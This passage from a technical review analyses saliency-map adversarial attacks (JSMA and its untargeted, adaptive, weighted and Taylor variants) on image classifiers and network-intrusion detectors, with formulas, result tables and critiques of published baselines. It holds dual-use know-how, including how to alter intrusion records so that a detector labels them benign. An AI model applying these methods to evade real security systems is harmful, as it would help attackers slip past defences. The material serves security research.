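| JSMA+F, nine targets side by side until one succeeds | 76 | 1 | 23 million |
| NT-JSMA+F | 8.8 | 1 | 2.7 million |
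| M-JSMA_F | 7.5 | 10 | 23 million |

The iteration count is half the mean L0 distance, multiplied by nine for the targeted attack, and each iteration scores 306,936 pairs. For M-JSMA the iteration count is a minimum, because iterations that change nothing don't add to the L0 distance. By this count, M-JSMA scores about as many pairs as the nine targeted runs, although it computes only a tenth as many Jacobians. NT-JSMA scores about a ninth as many pairs as either. These counts don't predict running time, because an efficient program could avoid most of the scoring when the map uses probabilities. But they show that it is misleading to call M-JSMA fast because it needs few iterations. Combey and colleagues, who ran both untargeted attacks, describe M-JSMA as the slower of the two.

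#### Two versions of the same table

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) republished the comparison in their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, with different numbers for the targeted attacks. The NT-JSMA and M-JSMA rows are identical to those of 2018, but JSMA+F now needs 34.8 changes on MNIST, 93.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 34.7 on CIFAR-10, up from 16.9, 17.0 and 15.0. JSMA−F has risen to 32.1, 82.2 and 36.9. The survey still describes these as results for the easiest target and doesn't mention that the numbers changed.

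As a result, the conclusion reversed. In 2018 Wiyatno and Xu described the lack of a target as a minor inefficiency, but in 2019 Wiyatno and colleagues wrote that NT-JSMA was much faster than the fastest targeted attacks on all three datasets, and that M-JSMA was faster still.

The 2018 numbers are more believable as results for the easiest target because they agree with the easiest-target results in the previous section, both Wiyatno and Xu's own on distilled networks and Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST. The 2019 numbers look more like averages over all targets. The survey says that the figure of 34.8 changes, or 4.4% of the pixels, corroborates Papernot and colleagues' original result, which was an average over all nine wrong classes.

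If this explanation is right, the two tables compare the untargeted attacks with different baselines. Compared with a targeted attack whose target was not chosen with hindsight, M-JSMA_F made 43% as many changes on MNIST, 20% as many on Fashion-MNIST and 50% as many on CIFAR-10. Either untargeted variant is therefore much better than committing to one arbitrary target. If the attacker can run a targeted attack on all nine classes, only M-JSMA offers an improvement, and only on MNIST.

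#### Smaller steps

Wiyatno and Xu repeated the 2018 comparison with θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, so each move was a tenth of the full range and no component could move more than half the range from its original value. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean L0 distance and the mean L2 distance.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA+F, easiest target | 100% / 41.6 / 1.95 | 99.9% / 30.4 / 0.61 | 100% / 23.6 / 0.60 |
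| JSMA−F, easiest target | 80.3% / 44.7 / 2.24 | 99.2% / 48.5 / 1.16 | 100% / 22.8 / 0.58 |
| NT-JSMA+F | 99.9% / 36.5 / 1.93 | 99.5% / 32.5 / 0.64 | 99.3% / 26.3 / 0.63 |
| NT-JSMA−F | 54.2% / 34.6 / 1.98 | 94.5% / 48.6 / 1.15 | 96.2% / 24.9 / 0.59 |
| M-JSMA_F | 98.2% / 31.5 / 1.71 | 99.5% / 30.3 / 0.60 | 98.4% / 23.3 / 0.54 |

M-JSMA_F looks much stronger here. It has the smallest Euclidean distance on every dataset, and only JSMA−F on CIFAR-10 changed fewer components. But M-JSMA_F also failed more often than JSMA+F, and the averages leave those failures out. This hardly matters on MNIST, where M-JSMA_F failed on 1.8% of images. Including them would raise its average to that of JSMA+F only if each needed nearly 600 changes. On CIFAR-10, about 42 changes per failed image would be enough. The L0 advantage is therefore reliable on MNIST but doubtful on the other datasets, much as it was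 with full steps.

Wiyatno and Xu also credit M-JSMA with excellent convergence speed in this test, but the L0 distance doesn't measure the number of iterations. With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the attack may change the same component five times or more, so changing 31.5 components could take 16 iterations or about 80.

The bound probably explains the low success of the lowering attacks on MNIST. White ink can't fall below 0.5, so an attack that only lowers pixel values can thin a stroke but can't erase it.

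On MNIST, the smaller steps more than doubled the number of changed components, but the increase was much smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, M-JSMA_F changed 34% more components than with full steps, while the L2 distance fell by three quarters, to 0.54. Spread over about 23 components, that is roughly 0.11 each, so most of them probably moved only once. For these images, moving a pixel all the way to 0 or 1 usually changes it far more than the attack needs.

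### Adaptive JSMA: a target, but no fixed direction

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on software that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of intrusion. The attacker needs the software to answer "benign", so an untargeted attack isn't enough. Changing every input in the same direction is also awkward, because many of the inputs are binary. Replacing one network service with another means setting one input to 0 and another to 1.

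Their Adaptive JSMA (AJSMA) tests each feature, meaning each component of the input, against both of the original sign conditions. For a target class t, a feature i is a candidate if

$$\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \ \text{and} \ \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} < 0\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{and} \ \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} > 0\right)$$

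A feature should be increased if it meets the left-hand condition and decreased if it meets the right-hand condition. AJSMA then scores the candidates with the 2015 formula and changes the one with the best score.

The formula above corrects an apparent misprint in the published condition, which has f_t in place of f_j in the last sum. As printed, the condition requires a derivative to be negative and a positive multiple of the same derivative to be positive. No feature could meet both requirements, so the attack would never lower any feature's value. The 2022 revision, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, repeats the error.

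AJSMA chooses features one at a time, so unlike M-JSMA it can raise one feature and lower the next. But it also loses the pair search, which made the sign test less strict. On the five-component toy classifier with class 2 as the target, the logit version lowers component 5, then component 4, then raises component 3, and gets stuck with logits of 1.9, 1.5 and −0.3. Components 1 and 2 would change the prediction, but each fails the sign test alone. If f stands for probabilities, every feature with a nonzero derivative passes one of the two conditions. The attack then lowers components 5 and 4, raises component 1, and reaches class 2 with three changes, one fewer than M-JSMA.

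#### Tests on network traffic and images

Most of the paper is about the rules that valid traffic must obey. Sheatsley and colleagues treat the protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) as the feature that governs the others, and infer from the training data which features occur with which protocol. If AJSMA switches the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which runs over TCP, the program also switches the protocol to TCP and zeroes every feature that TCP doesn't allow. These repairs count towards the L0 distance.

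They tested the attack on two collections of network traffic, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and on two image collections, MNIST and the German road signs of GTSRB. For each collection they trained five networks on separate fifths of the training data. These are the success rates when AJSMA attacked a network whose weights it could use:

| Data | Inputs to the network | Test accuracy | Success rate over the five networks |
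|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 123 | 77% | 99–100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 75% | 100% |
| MNIST | 784 | 98% | 99–100% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 82% | 94–99% |

For one of the NSL-KDD networks, they attacked 3,884 records that the network had not already labelled benign and changed 4.18 features on average, or 3.39% of the inputs. The 2022 version lists a success rate of 3.99% for one kind of intrusion in that run, and 99% or 100% for the others. The 3.99% is probably another slip, because the 2020 version has "3.99%" where the rest of its list suggests "3: 99%", meaning 99% for class 3.

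In a harder test, Sheatsley and colleagues let the attacker change only a random subset of the 41 original traffic features. Success began to fall noticeably at about 12 controllable features, but was still slightly below 50% with five. The traffic classifiers are easy to fool partly because a few features are heavily skewed. For example, nearly all the altered records in one run used the chat service IRC, which appears mostly in benign traffic in the data.

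Examples made for one network often failed on another. On NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, they fooled the other networks of the same design 73% of the time on average, but at most 3% of the time on GTSRB. Sheatsley and colleagues suspect the stopping rule is the cause, because the attack stops as soon as the label changes and leaves the input just across the boundary. The same would apply to NT-JSMA and M-JSMA, which also stop at the first wrong label.

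None of these tests isolates the benefit of choosing the direction. Sheatsley and colleagues say that this choice directly improved JSMA's success rate, but they report no run of plain JSMA on the same networks, and they remark that AJSMA behaves much like the original on images. The 2015 success rate isn't comparable, because it covers all nine wrong digits, whereas the AJSMA runs on MNIST appear to aim only at 0, an easy target.

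## Weighting by class probability and by remaining pixel range

NT-JSMA, M-JSMA and AJSMA give the search more freedom over the class or the direction, but when they use logits, β still weights every other class equally, however unlikely. In 2020 Combey and colleagues published two targeted attacks that weight these classes by probability. The weighted attack, WJSMA, multiplies the gradient of each non-target class by that class's probability. The Taylor attack, TJSMA, does the same and also accounts for how far each component can still move. Both attacks work on logits and keep the 2015 loop and its pair search.

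### What equal weights get wrong

Combey and colleagues explain the problem with an image for which the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.50, class 2 0.49, class 3 0.01, and any others practically zero. The attacker wants class 2, so class 1 is the only serious rival. JSMA still gives a pixel a higher score for lowering the logits of the remaining classes, whose probabilities can hardly fall. Combey and colleagues prefer to rely on the gradient of class 1, whose probability can fall by up to 0.5.

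Suppose there are four classes and the attacker can brighten one of two grey pixels, A or B. The Z columns show how fast each logit changes as the pixel gets brighter.

| Pixel | Z₁ | Z₂ (target) | Z₃ | Z₄ | β, equal weights | β, weighted | JSMA score | WJSMA score | Derivative of log F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3.5 | 0.24 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.27 |

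Both pixels raise the target's logit at the same rate, so their scores differ only because of β. JSMA picks B, which scores 3.5. Class 4 contributes 3 to that score and class 3 contributes 1, while class 1, the most probable rival, subtracts 0.5 because its logit rises. WJSMA multiplies the gradients of classes 1, 3 and 4 by their probabilities, which are 0.50, 0.01 and about 0. B's weighted β is then 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, which has the wrong sign, so B scores zero and WJSMA picks A. The last column supports this choice, because A raises the logarithm of the target's probability almost four times as fast as B.

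In this image the mistake would have little effect on JSMA. Classes 1 and 2 are so close that raising A by about 0.01 or B by about 0.04 would change the prediction. If either pixel starts out dark, saturating it is enough. The choice of pixel matters more when the target class is far behind the predicted class, because the attack then needs many pixels and loses part of the possible gain on each.

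The little evidence available doesn't show that the weights help more when there are more classes, even though more of β then comes from classes that have no chance of becoming the predicted class. Gao and colleagues compared WJSMA with the untargeted form of JSMA, changing eight pixels per image. WJSMA's success rate was 7.8 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 5.9 points higher on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They used a different trained network for each dataset, so this is weak evidence either way.

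### The weighted map

The weights come from the derivative of log F_t, which an earlier section derived from the softmax. Write D for this derivative, α for the effect on the target's logit, as before, and β^W for the weighted sum over the other classes:

$$D_i = \frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\,\alpha_i - \beta^W_i, \qquad \beta^W_i = \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

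To make D large, Combey and colleagues set out to make the first term large and β^W small, and they require the first to be positive and the second negative. They then combine the two in the same way as JSMA:

$$S^W_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i\,|\beta^W_i| & \text{when } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \beta^W_i \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

For a pair p and q, the attack adds the effects before it tests the signs and multiplies:

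$$S^W_{pq} = \begin{cases} (\alpha_p + \alpha_q)\,|\beta^W_p + \beta^W_q| & \text{when } \alpha_p + \alpha_q \ge 0 \text{ and } \beta^W_p + \beta^W_q \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

Implementing the attack from the earlier preprint requires care with notation, because Combey and colleagues use F for the logits and p for the probabilities there, but Z for the logits and F for the probabilities in the journal version. The preprint's pairwise formula also mistakenly uses the target's gradient in the last sum instead of the gradients of the other classes. The journal version corrects this.

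The two sign conditions guarantee that, to first order, the target's probability does not fall. If α is at least zero and β^W is at most zero, both terms in D are nonnegative, so D is too. D is strictly positive whenever the score is. JSMA's conditions give no such guarantee, because they test the unweighted sum, which can be negative while the weighted one is positive. For example, suppose raising B increased the logit of class 1 at a rate of 2 instead of 0.5. B's unweighted β would be 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 and its JSMA score would be 2, still ahead of A. But β^W would be 0.99 and D would be 0.51 − 0.99 = −0.48, so JSMA would choose a pixel that makes the target less likely.

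The guarantee holds only to first order, so saturating a pixel can still lower the target's probability. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. B in its original form has a positive derivative of 0.27, so raising it would help, but WJSMA gives it the same score as a harmful pixel.

WJSMA still accepts some components that JSMA rejects. In the three-component toy classifier, component 1 fails JSMA's test on its own, but its weighted β is −0.76, so WJSMA scores it 3 × 0.76 = 2.28, compared with 0.44 for component 3 and zero for component 2. A WJSMA search over single components therefore saturates component 1 and reaches class 2 with one change, whereas the same search with JSMA's map got stuck. The pairwise WJSMA search picks components 1 and 2, as JSMA did, and needs two changes.

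Combey and colleagues found that pairs also gave better results than single components for WJSMA on real images, although each iteration takes more computation. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the pair search still helps once the weights are added.

### Counting the distance a pixel can still move

WJSMA, like JSMA, ranks components by how fast the logits respond and ignores how far the component can go. Combey and colleagues ask what the attack should do with two components that have the same WJSMA score when one of them is already close to its maximum. Saturating that one will change the image very little, so the search should prefer the other. They propose to multiply the remaining distance by the derivative of log F_t. With components scaled from 0 to 1, this is

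$$(1 - x_i)\,D_i$$

This product is also the first-order Taylor estimate of how much log F_t will change when the attack saturates the component: a rate of change multiplied by a distance. TJSMA applies the idea to each gradient in the weighted map. Write r_i = 1 − x_i for the remaining range. For a single component,

$$\alpha^T_i = r_i\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta^T_i = r_i \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

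and the score is α^T · |β^T| when α^T ≥ 0 and β^T ≤ 0, and zero otherwise. For a pair, the attack adds the two α^T values and the two β^T values first, as before.

Suppose pixel A from the example has a brightness of 0.9, and a new pixel C has a brightness of 0.1 and logit gradients (−0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). The logits are slightly less sensitive to C than to A, but C's brightness can increase nine times as much.

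| Pixel | Value now | Remaining range | WJSMA score | TJSMA score | Estimated rise in log F₂ | F₂ after saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.101 | 54% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.259 | 0.727 | 80% |

WJSMA picks A and TJSMA picks C. The last column, which assumes that the logit gradients stay constant, shows that C raises the target's probability far more. The estimated rise of 0.727 in log F₂ for C would multiply a probability of 0.49 by 2.07 and bring it to 1.01, which is impossible. The actual rise is 0.489, because increases in the logit add less as the probability approaches one. The estimate ranks these two pixels correctly but does not accurately predict the result of changing C.

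TJSMA multiplies both factors of the product by the range r, so a single component's TJSMA score is its WJSMA score times r². This penalizes bright pixels as much as the Taylor estimate does, even though the estimate contains r only once, because the WJSMA score is itself a product of two gradients. Its square root behaves like a single gradient, and taking square roots doesn't change a ranking, so TJSMA orders components by r times the square root of the WJSMA score. Multiplying the WJSMA score by r only once would give the range too little influence.

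For pairs, the ranges don't factor out, so they can change which pairs pass the sign test. Under WJSMA, C and B pass together because C lowers class 1 by more than B raises it (β^W = −0.40 + 0.24 = −0.16). If C were at 0.9 and B at 0.1, C could increase by only 0.1 and B by 0.9. TJSMA's β would then be 0.1 × (−0.40) + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.18, and it would reject the pair.

On handwritten digits, the range probably matters less often than this example suggests. The background pixels start at 0, so they all have a range of 1, and TJSMA ranks pairs of them just as WJSMA does. The two attacks can differ only over the grey pixels, which are mostly at the edges of the strokes. Combey and colleagues plot one attack, turning a 1 into a 5, that seems to follow this pattern. TJSMA behaves like WJSMA at first, then finds a more vulnerable component and finishes much sooner. Both change the two class probabilities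 earlier than JSMA does. A colour photograph has intermediate values almost everywhere, so the range should affect more of the pixel choices there.

The range factor suits only an attack that takes full steps. With a step size of θ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.1 and another at 0.5 would both move by 0.1, but TJSMA would still give the darker one more weight. The right factor would then be the smaller of θ and 1 − x. Combey and colleagues use θ = 1 in their targeted tests, so the mismatch doesn't affect their results.

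The paper's pseudocode for the pair search could also mislead someone who implements it literally. It removes the chosen pair from the search domain but not the two components, so another pair can still include a component that the attack has already saturated. WJSMA could then choose that component again and count its gradient even though it can't change any further. TJSMA avoids this because a saturated component has a range of zero and contributes nothing. The paper's own programs were adapted from the JSMA code in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, and presumably remove both components.

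### Lowering pixels

Combey and colleagues note that versions that lower components follow the same logic. For WJSMA, the attacker reverses the two sign conditions, as in JSMA, and the score is |α| · β^W. The first-order guarantee still holds because lowering the component changes log F_t at the rate −D = −(1 − F_t)α + β^W, and neither term can be negative under the reversed conditions.

For TJSMA the range must change as well, because a component that moves down can travel only as far as 0. The factor 1 − x becomes x, or x − θ_min when the values don't start at 0:

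$$S^{T-}_i = \begin{cases} \left|x_i \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\right| \cdot x_i \displaystyle\sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} & \text{when } \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} \le 0 \text{ and } \displaystyle\sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

The five-component toy classifier from the previous section shows the effect of this factor. M-JSMA wasted an iteration there by lowering components 4 and 5, which were already at 0.1. With class 2 as the target, an attack that compared WJSMA scores in both directions would make the same mistake, because lowering that pair scores 17.6 and raising components 1 and 2 scores only 6.7. Including the ranges changes these scores to 0.18 and 3.9, so TJSMA would raise components 1 and 2 and reach class 2 immediately.

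### A product where the derivation gives a sum

When the sign conditions hold, the derivative D is the sum of two nonnegative terms, (1 − F_t)α and |β^W|. WJSMA instead multiplies α by |β^W|. The product comes from the 2015 map, and Combey and colleagues don't explain why it should suit the new derivation. Replacing the sum with a product changes the order of the components, but leaving 1 − F_t out of the product does not, because that factor is the same for every component.

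The sum and the product are related. The sum of two non-negative numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so for every component that passes the test,

$$D_i \ge 2\sqrt{(1 - F_t)\,S^W_i}$$

A high WJSMA score therefore guarantees a large derivative, but a pixel with a low score can also have one. The two sides are equal when both terms have the same size, as they nearly do for pixel A (0.51 and 0.50). A fourth pixel, D, with logit gradients (−0.2, 2, 0, 0), has terms of 1.02 and 0.10, so its derivative is 1.12, larger than A's 1.01. Its WJSMA score is only 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so WJSMA ranks A above D.

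An attacker has no obvious reason to want that balance, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. D widens the gap between classes 2 and 1 at a rate of 2.2, and A widens it at a rate of 2. That gap determines which of the two classes is more probable, regardless of which logit changes.

The weights also don't remove JSMA's sensitivity to a shift of all the logits together. Subtracting half of pixel B's value from every logit leaves the probabilities and B's derivative of 0.27 unchanged, but it changes B's logit gradients to (0, 0.5, −1.5, −3.5). B's weighted β falls from 0.24 to −0.015, so B passes a test that it failed before. Any component with a positive derivative would pass after a suitable shift of this kind. WJSMA's rejection of B therefore depends on an arbitrary feature of how the network represents its scores.

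Over many iterations, the product might keep a third class from overtaking the target, because it requires a pixel to raise the target itself. A pixel with gradients (−3, −1, 1, 0) has a derivative of 0.98, nearly as high as A's, because it sharply lowers class 1. But it also lowers the target's logit and raises that of class 3, which hardly affects the derivative while class 3 has a probability of 1%. WJSMA rejects the pixel because α is negative. This advantage is speculative, and the protection isn't dependable, since a shift in the logits can change the sign of α.

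#### The simpler rule

An attack could rank components by D. This gives the same order as JSMA+F, the probability version of the original attack, so the attack needs neither the pair search nor the full Jacobian. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out that the computation needed for a full Jacobian grows with the number of components times the number of classes, and that the literature has largely overlooked this.

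In their targeted experiments, Combey and colleagues compared JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA, all with logits and pairs, and did not test the simpler rule. They remark that versions based on probabilities had performed well in earlier work, but include them only among their untargeted attacks. Their targeted results can therefore show that weighted logits work better than equally weighted ones, but not that the weighted product works better than the derivative that motivated it.

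The untargeted road-sign experiment described in the section on logits and probabilities comes closest to testing whether the weighted product helps. NT-JSMA with probabilities follows the derivative of the true class's probability, and NT-WJSMA with logits uses the weighted product. On the imitation network that both attacked directly, their success rates differed by at most 1.1 percentage points at every budget. With 1% of the components changed, the plain derivative succeeded on 75.3% of 1,000 images and the weighted product on 75.4%. On the original classifier, the altered images from the plain derivative succeeded more often than those from the weighted product at all five budgets, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. On this evidence the product has no advantage, although one untargeted experiment on one pair of networks doesn't establish whether it helps in targeted attacks.

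NT-TJSMA with logits beat the plain derivative on the imitation network, with 78.6% success at the 1% budget. That comparison changes two things at once, because TJSMA adds both the range and the product. A fair comparison would be with the derivative multiplied by the range, which is the quantity Combey and colleagues started from, but they didn't test it.

A related group soon used that quantity in a different kind of attack. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, share one author, Hatem Hajri, with the weighted attacks. Their method for raising components picks the one with the largest value of

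$$(1 - x_i)\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

which gives the same order as (1 − x_i)D_i. They reach it by another route. They imagine adding random noise that can only raise the component, with a typical size equal to its remaining range, and expand the expected probability of the target. The leading term is proportional to the expression above. The attack works on one component at a time, with no product and no pairs. Unlike the JSMA variants, it does draw random numbers: it tries several random step sizes for the chosen component, usually ten, and keeps the one that raises the target's probability most.

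Césaire and colleagues report no average results for WJSMA or TJSMA. They plot results for one ImageNet photograph, on which a single-component attack from the JSMA family made no progress in more than 3,000 iterations, while their own attack reached its target in fewer than 400. They attribute the difference to the older attacks' maximal steps. But their attack also ranked the components differently and could both raise and lower them, so we can't tell from the plot which of the three differences mattered. One photograph would be weak evidence in any case.

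FastJSMA, by Gao and colleagues, also adds where JSMA multiplies. It computes one gradient for suppressing the current class and another for raising the alternatives, rescales both, adds them, and then changes one pixel at a time. With eight pixels changed, it succeeded on 43.98% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.56% for WJSMA. This result isn't evidence against the derivative rule, because FastJSMA's sum is a different quantity. FastJSMA computes the second gradient to raise every alternative class by the same amount, whatever its probability, and the rescaling multiplies the first gradient by the number of classes.

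A clean comparison would keep the loop, the step size and the network the same and change only the rule that ranks the components. Sheatsley and colleagues took this approach. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, which they ran on seven datasets. One part is a choice between a JSMA-style product map and the plain gradient, either of which can guide a search that changes one component at a time. But their product map gives all the classes equal weight, so it approximates JSMA's ranking rule, not WJSMA's. They also found that a part's advantage depended on the dataset, how the network was trained and the other parts of the attack, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

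## Gains of the targeted weighted attacks

In their 2020 targeted experiments, Combey and colleagues changed only the saliency map and kept the search loop, step size and network the same. The experiments therefore measure how much a logit attack gains from weighting the other classes by probability, and how much more it gains from also accounting for how far each input feature can still change.

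For MNIST, they trained LeNet-5, the design that Papernot and colleagues had attacked in 2015. For CIFAR-10, they trained a deeper network with seven convolutional layers, which correctly classified 99.96% of its training images but only 83.81% of the test images. They attacked the correctly classified images: 60,000 training and 9,949 test digits, and 9,995 training and 8,381 test photographs. Each of the three attacks targeted all nine wrong classes for every image, for a total of about 795,000 attempts per attack.

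The distortion budget was 14.5% of the components on MNIST, as in 2015, and 3.7% on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, almost four times as many as an MNIST image, so both budgets allow 56 iterations, or 112 changed components. All runs raised components to their maximum in one step.

| Images | Measure | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training | Success rate | 87.68% | 97.14% | 98.66% |
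| MNIST, training | Mean L0 | 44.34 | 37.86 | 35.22 |
| MNIST, test | Success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, test | Mean L0 | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, training | Success rate | 86.17% | 95.91% | 97.40% |
| CIFAR-10, training | Mean L0 | 47.00 | 38.54 | 36.86 |
| CIFAR-10, test | Success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, test | Mean L0 | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

Both weighted attacks succeed more often than JSMA and change fewer components when they do, so one measure doesn't improve at the expense of the other. On the MNIST test images, JSMA failed in 12.66% of attempts, WJSMA in 3.02% and TJSMA in 1.32%. (CW L0, Carlini and Wagner's much slower optimisation attack, changes fewer components still.)

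Most of TJSMA's gain comes from the probability weights, which account for 9.64 of its 11.34 extra percentage points in success rate on the MNIST test images and 10.08 of its 12.05 on CIFAR-10. The previous section suggested that the remaining range should affect more choices in colour photographs, but the results don't show a larger benefit there. Adding the range reduced the number of changed components by 2.6 on MNIST and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, and raised the success rate by a little under two points on both.

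With this many attempts, the choice of images can hardly explain a gap of ten points. The choice of network could matter much more, and the table covers only one network per dataset. Gao and colleagues measured WJSMA again in 2025, but they compared it with an untargeted JSMA, so their measurements can't be used to check the results in the table.

### What the mean L0 leaves out

As noted in the first section, averaging only over successful attempts can make a better attack look worse. The effect could be large here, because JSMA's average excludes the 12.66% of MNIST test attempts that failed, while TJSMA's excludes only 1.32%.

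Suppose JSMA succeeds on eight of ten images with 40 changes each and fails on the other two. A second attack succeeds on the same eight with 36 changes each and on the other two with 100 each. The second attack does better on every image, yet its mean L0 over successful attacks is 48.8, compared with 40 for JSMA.

To reduce this bias, we can average over all attempts and count each failure as 112 changes, the full budget. Combey and colleagues don't report this average, but it follows approximately from their results:

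| Test images | Attempts counted | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Successes only | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| MNIST | All | 53.2 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Successes only | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 56.1 | 42.5 | 39.7 |

TJSMA's advantage over JSMA grows from 9.1 to 16.6 components on MNIST and from 8.7 to 16.4 on CIFAR-10. The published averages therefore understate by nearly half how many fewer components TJSMA changes than JSMA before stopping.

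### How often each attack wins

Comparing the attacks on the same image and target avoids the problem of different averages. Combey and colleagues call an attack strictly dominant on an example if it needs fewer iterations than both of the others. TJSMA was strictly dominant on the largest share of examples in both datasets, followed by WJSMA.

This measure ignores the size of a win, so finishing one iteration sooner counts as much as finishing thirty sooner. It also leaves out every example on which WJSMA and TJSMA tie and both beat JSMA, which makes JSMA look stronger than it was. For example, if JSMA takes 24 iterations and the other two take 20 each, no attack is dominant. Such ties are probably common on MNIST, because the two weighted maps rank pairs of black pixels identically. Combey and colleagues point out that the weighted attacks do better when each is compared with JSMA alone.

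JSMA beats the weighted attacks on some examples, and WJSMA beats TJSMA on a large share of the examples. But JSMA's margin is smaller when it wins than when it loses. On the MNIST examples where JSMA did better, the weighted attacks changed fewer than 10 extra components on average. Where JSMA did worse, it changed over 17 more than they did. The gap on CIFAR-10 was similar.

### A less accurate network

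The gain in percentage points depends on the network. On the weaker LeNet-5 that Combey and colleagues also trained, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and both weighted attacks in more than 99.5%. The gain was therefore about three points, out of a possible 3.3.

They chose the more accurate network for the main experiment partly because it was "giving us more advantage with respect to JSMA". The choice is defensible, since an attack that almost always succeeds leaves little room for comparison. But a reader who sees only the main tables will expect a ten-point improvement that another network of the same design doesn't show.

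The share of JSMA's failures that weighting removes varies less between the two networks than the gain in percentage points. On the less accurate network, the failure rate fell from 3.3% to under 0.5%, a reduction of at least 85%. On the more accurate one, WJSMA removed 76% of JSMA's failures and TJSMA removed 90%. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but this suggests that the gain in points depends mostly on how often JSMA fails.

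*probabilistic jsma*, the code that Combey and colleagues released, uses label smoothing by default, which trains a network to assign the correct class somewhat less than 100% probability. This could affect WJSMA and TJSMA more than JSMA, because only they use the probabilities as weights. The paper doesn't mention smoothing, and its MNIST network was trained for 20 passes through the data instead of the code's default of 6, so the published networks may not have used the default smoothing either.

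### The missing probability baseline

The gains also depend on which version of JSMA serves as the baseline. Combey and colleagues define the map with logits and say they used the original JSMA implementation in CleverHans. The attack in a version of CleverHans from about 2019 computes the derivative of each logit and uses the softmax only to check whether the image has reached the target class. The baseline was therefore almost certainly JSMA-Z.

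There is slight doubt that the baseline used logits, because the paper cites the report on an older CleverHans release, 2.1.0. That release had two implementations of JSMA, and the optional one took derivatives of the probabilities. The 2019 version no longer has that option, and the results also fit a logit baseline better. In the untargeted road-sign test, the weighted logit attack clearly beat the plain logit attack but hardly differed from the plain probability attack.

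The targeted tests do not include JSMA-F. This is a large gap in the evidence, because JSMA-F already contains the probability weights and needs no pair search. The published code can switch between logits and probabilities, but only for untargeted attacks.

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 results give some idea of what the missing comparison might show. For a random target on MNIST, JSMA-F changed 20% fewer components than JSMA-Z. In the 2020 tests on MNIST, WJSMA's mean L0 was 15% lower than JSMA's, and TJSMA's was 20% lower. Just switching to probabilities might therefore help as much on digits as the new maps do.

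On CIFAR-10, however, JSMA-F needed almost twice as many changes as JSMA-Z in Carlini and Wagner's tests. If that pattern held for the 2020 network, WJSMA and TJSMA would easily beat JSMA-F. Carlini and Wagner used different networks and set no limit on the number of changes, so these comparisons can't replace a direct test.

The test would be easy to run because the 2019 CleverHans code already computes both the logits and the probabilities in each iteration. Switching the attack to probabilities would only require changing one variable in the line that takes the derivatives. The experimenter would also have to check that very small derivatives don't round to zero.

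### Running time, singly and in batches

Combey and colleagues timed the attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, processing one image at a time on an Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics processor. JSMA took 3,964 seconds, WJSMA 3,092 and TJSMA 2,797, making WJSMA 1.28 times as fast as JSMA and TJSMA about 1.4 times as fast. The researchers attribute the speedup mainly to fewer iterations, since the weights add only a few multiplications to each one.

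The times support this explanation. With nine targets per image, the test involved roughly 9,000 attempts, so JSMA took 0.44 seconds per attempt, WJSMA 0.34 and TJSMA 0.31. Halving the all-attempts averages from the earlier table gives 26.6, 20.2 and 18.3 iterations per attempt, so each attack took about 0.017 seconds per iteration. Based on the averages over successes alone, TJSMA would be only 1.26 times as fast as JSMA, which is further evidence that those averages understate its advantage.

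This advantage disappeared when Combey and colleagues processed 1,000 images together. All three attacks then took about 250 seconds, so JSMA ran 16 times as fast as before and TJSMA 11 times as fast.

The times became equal because of how the CleverHans code handles batches. It stops changing an image that has reached its target, but keeps the image in the batch and continues the loop until every image is finished or the iteration limit is reached. A single failure therefore makes the whole batch run for all 56 iterations. TJSMA fails on about 13 of every 1,000 attempts (1.32%). JSMA fails on about 127, but its batch can't run for more than 56 iterations either.

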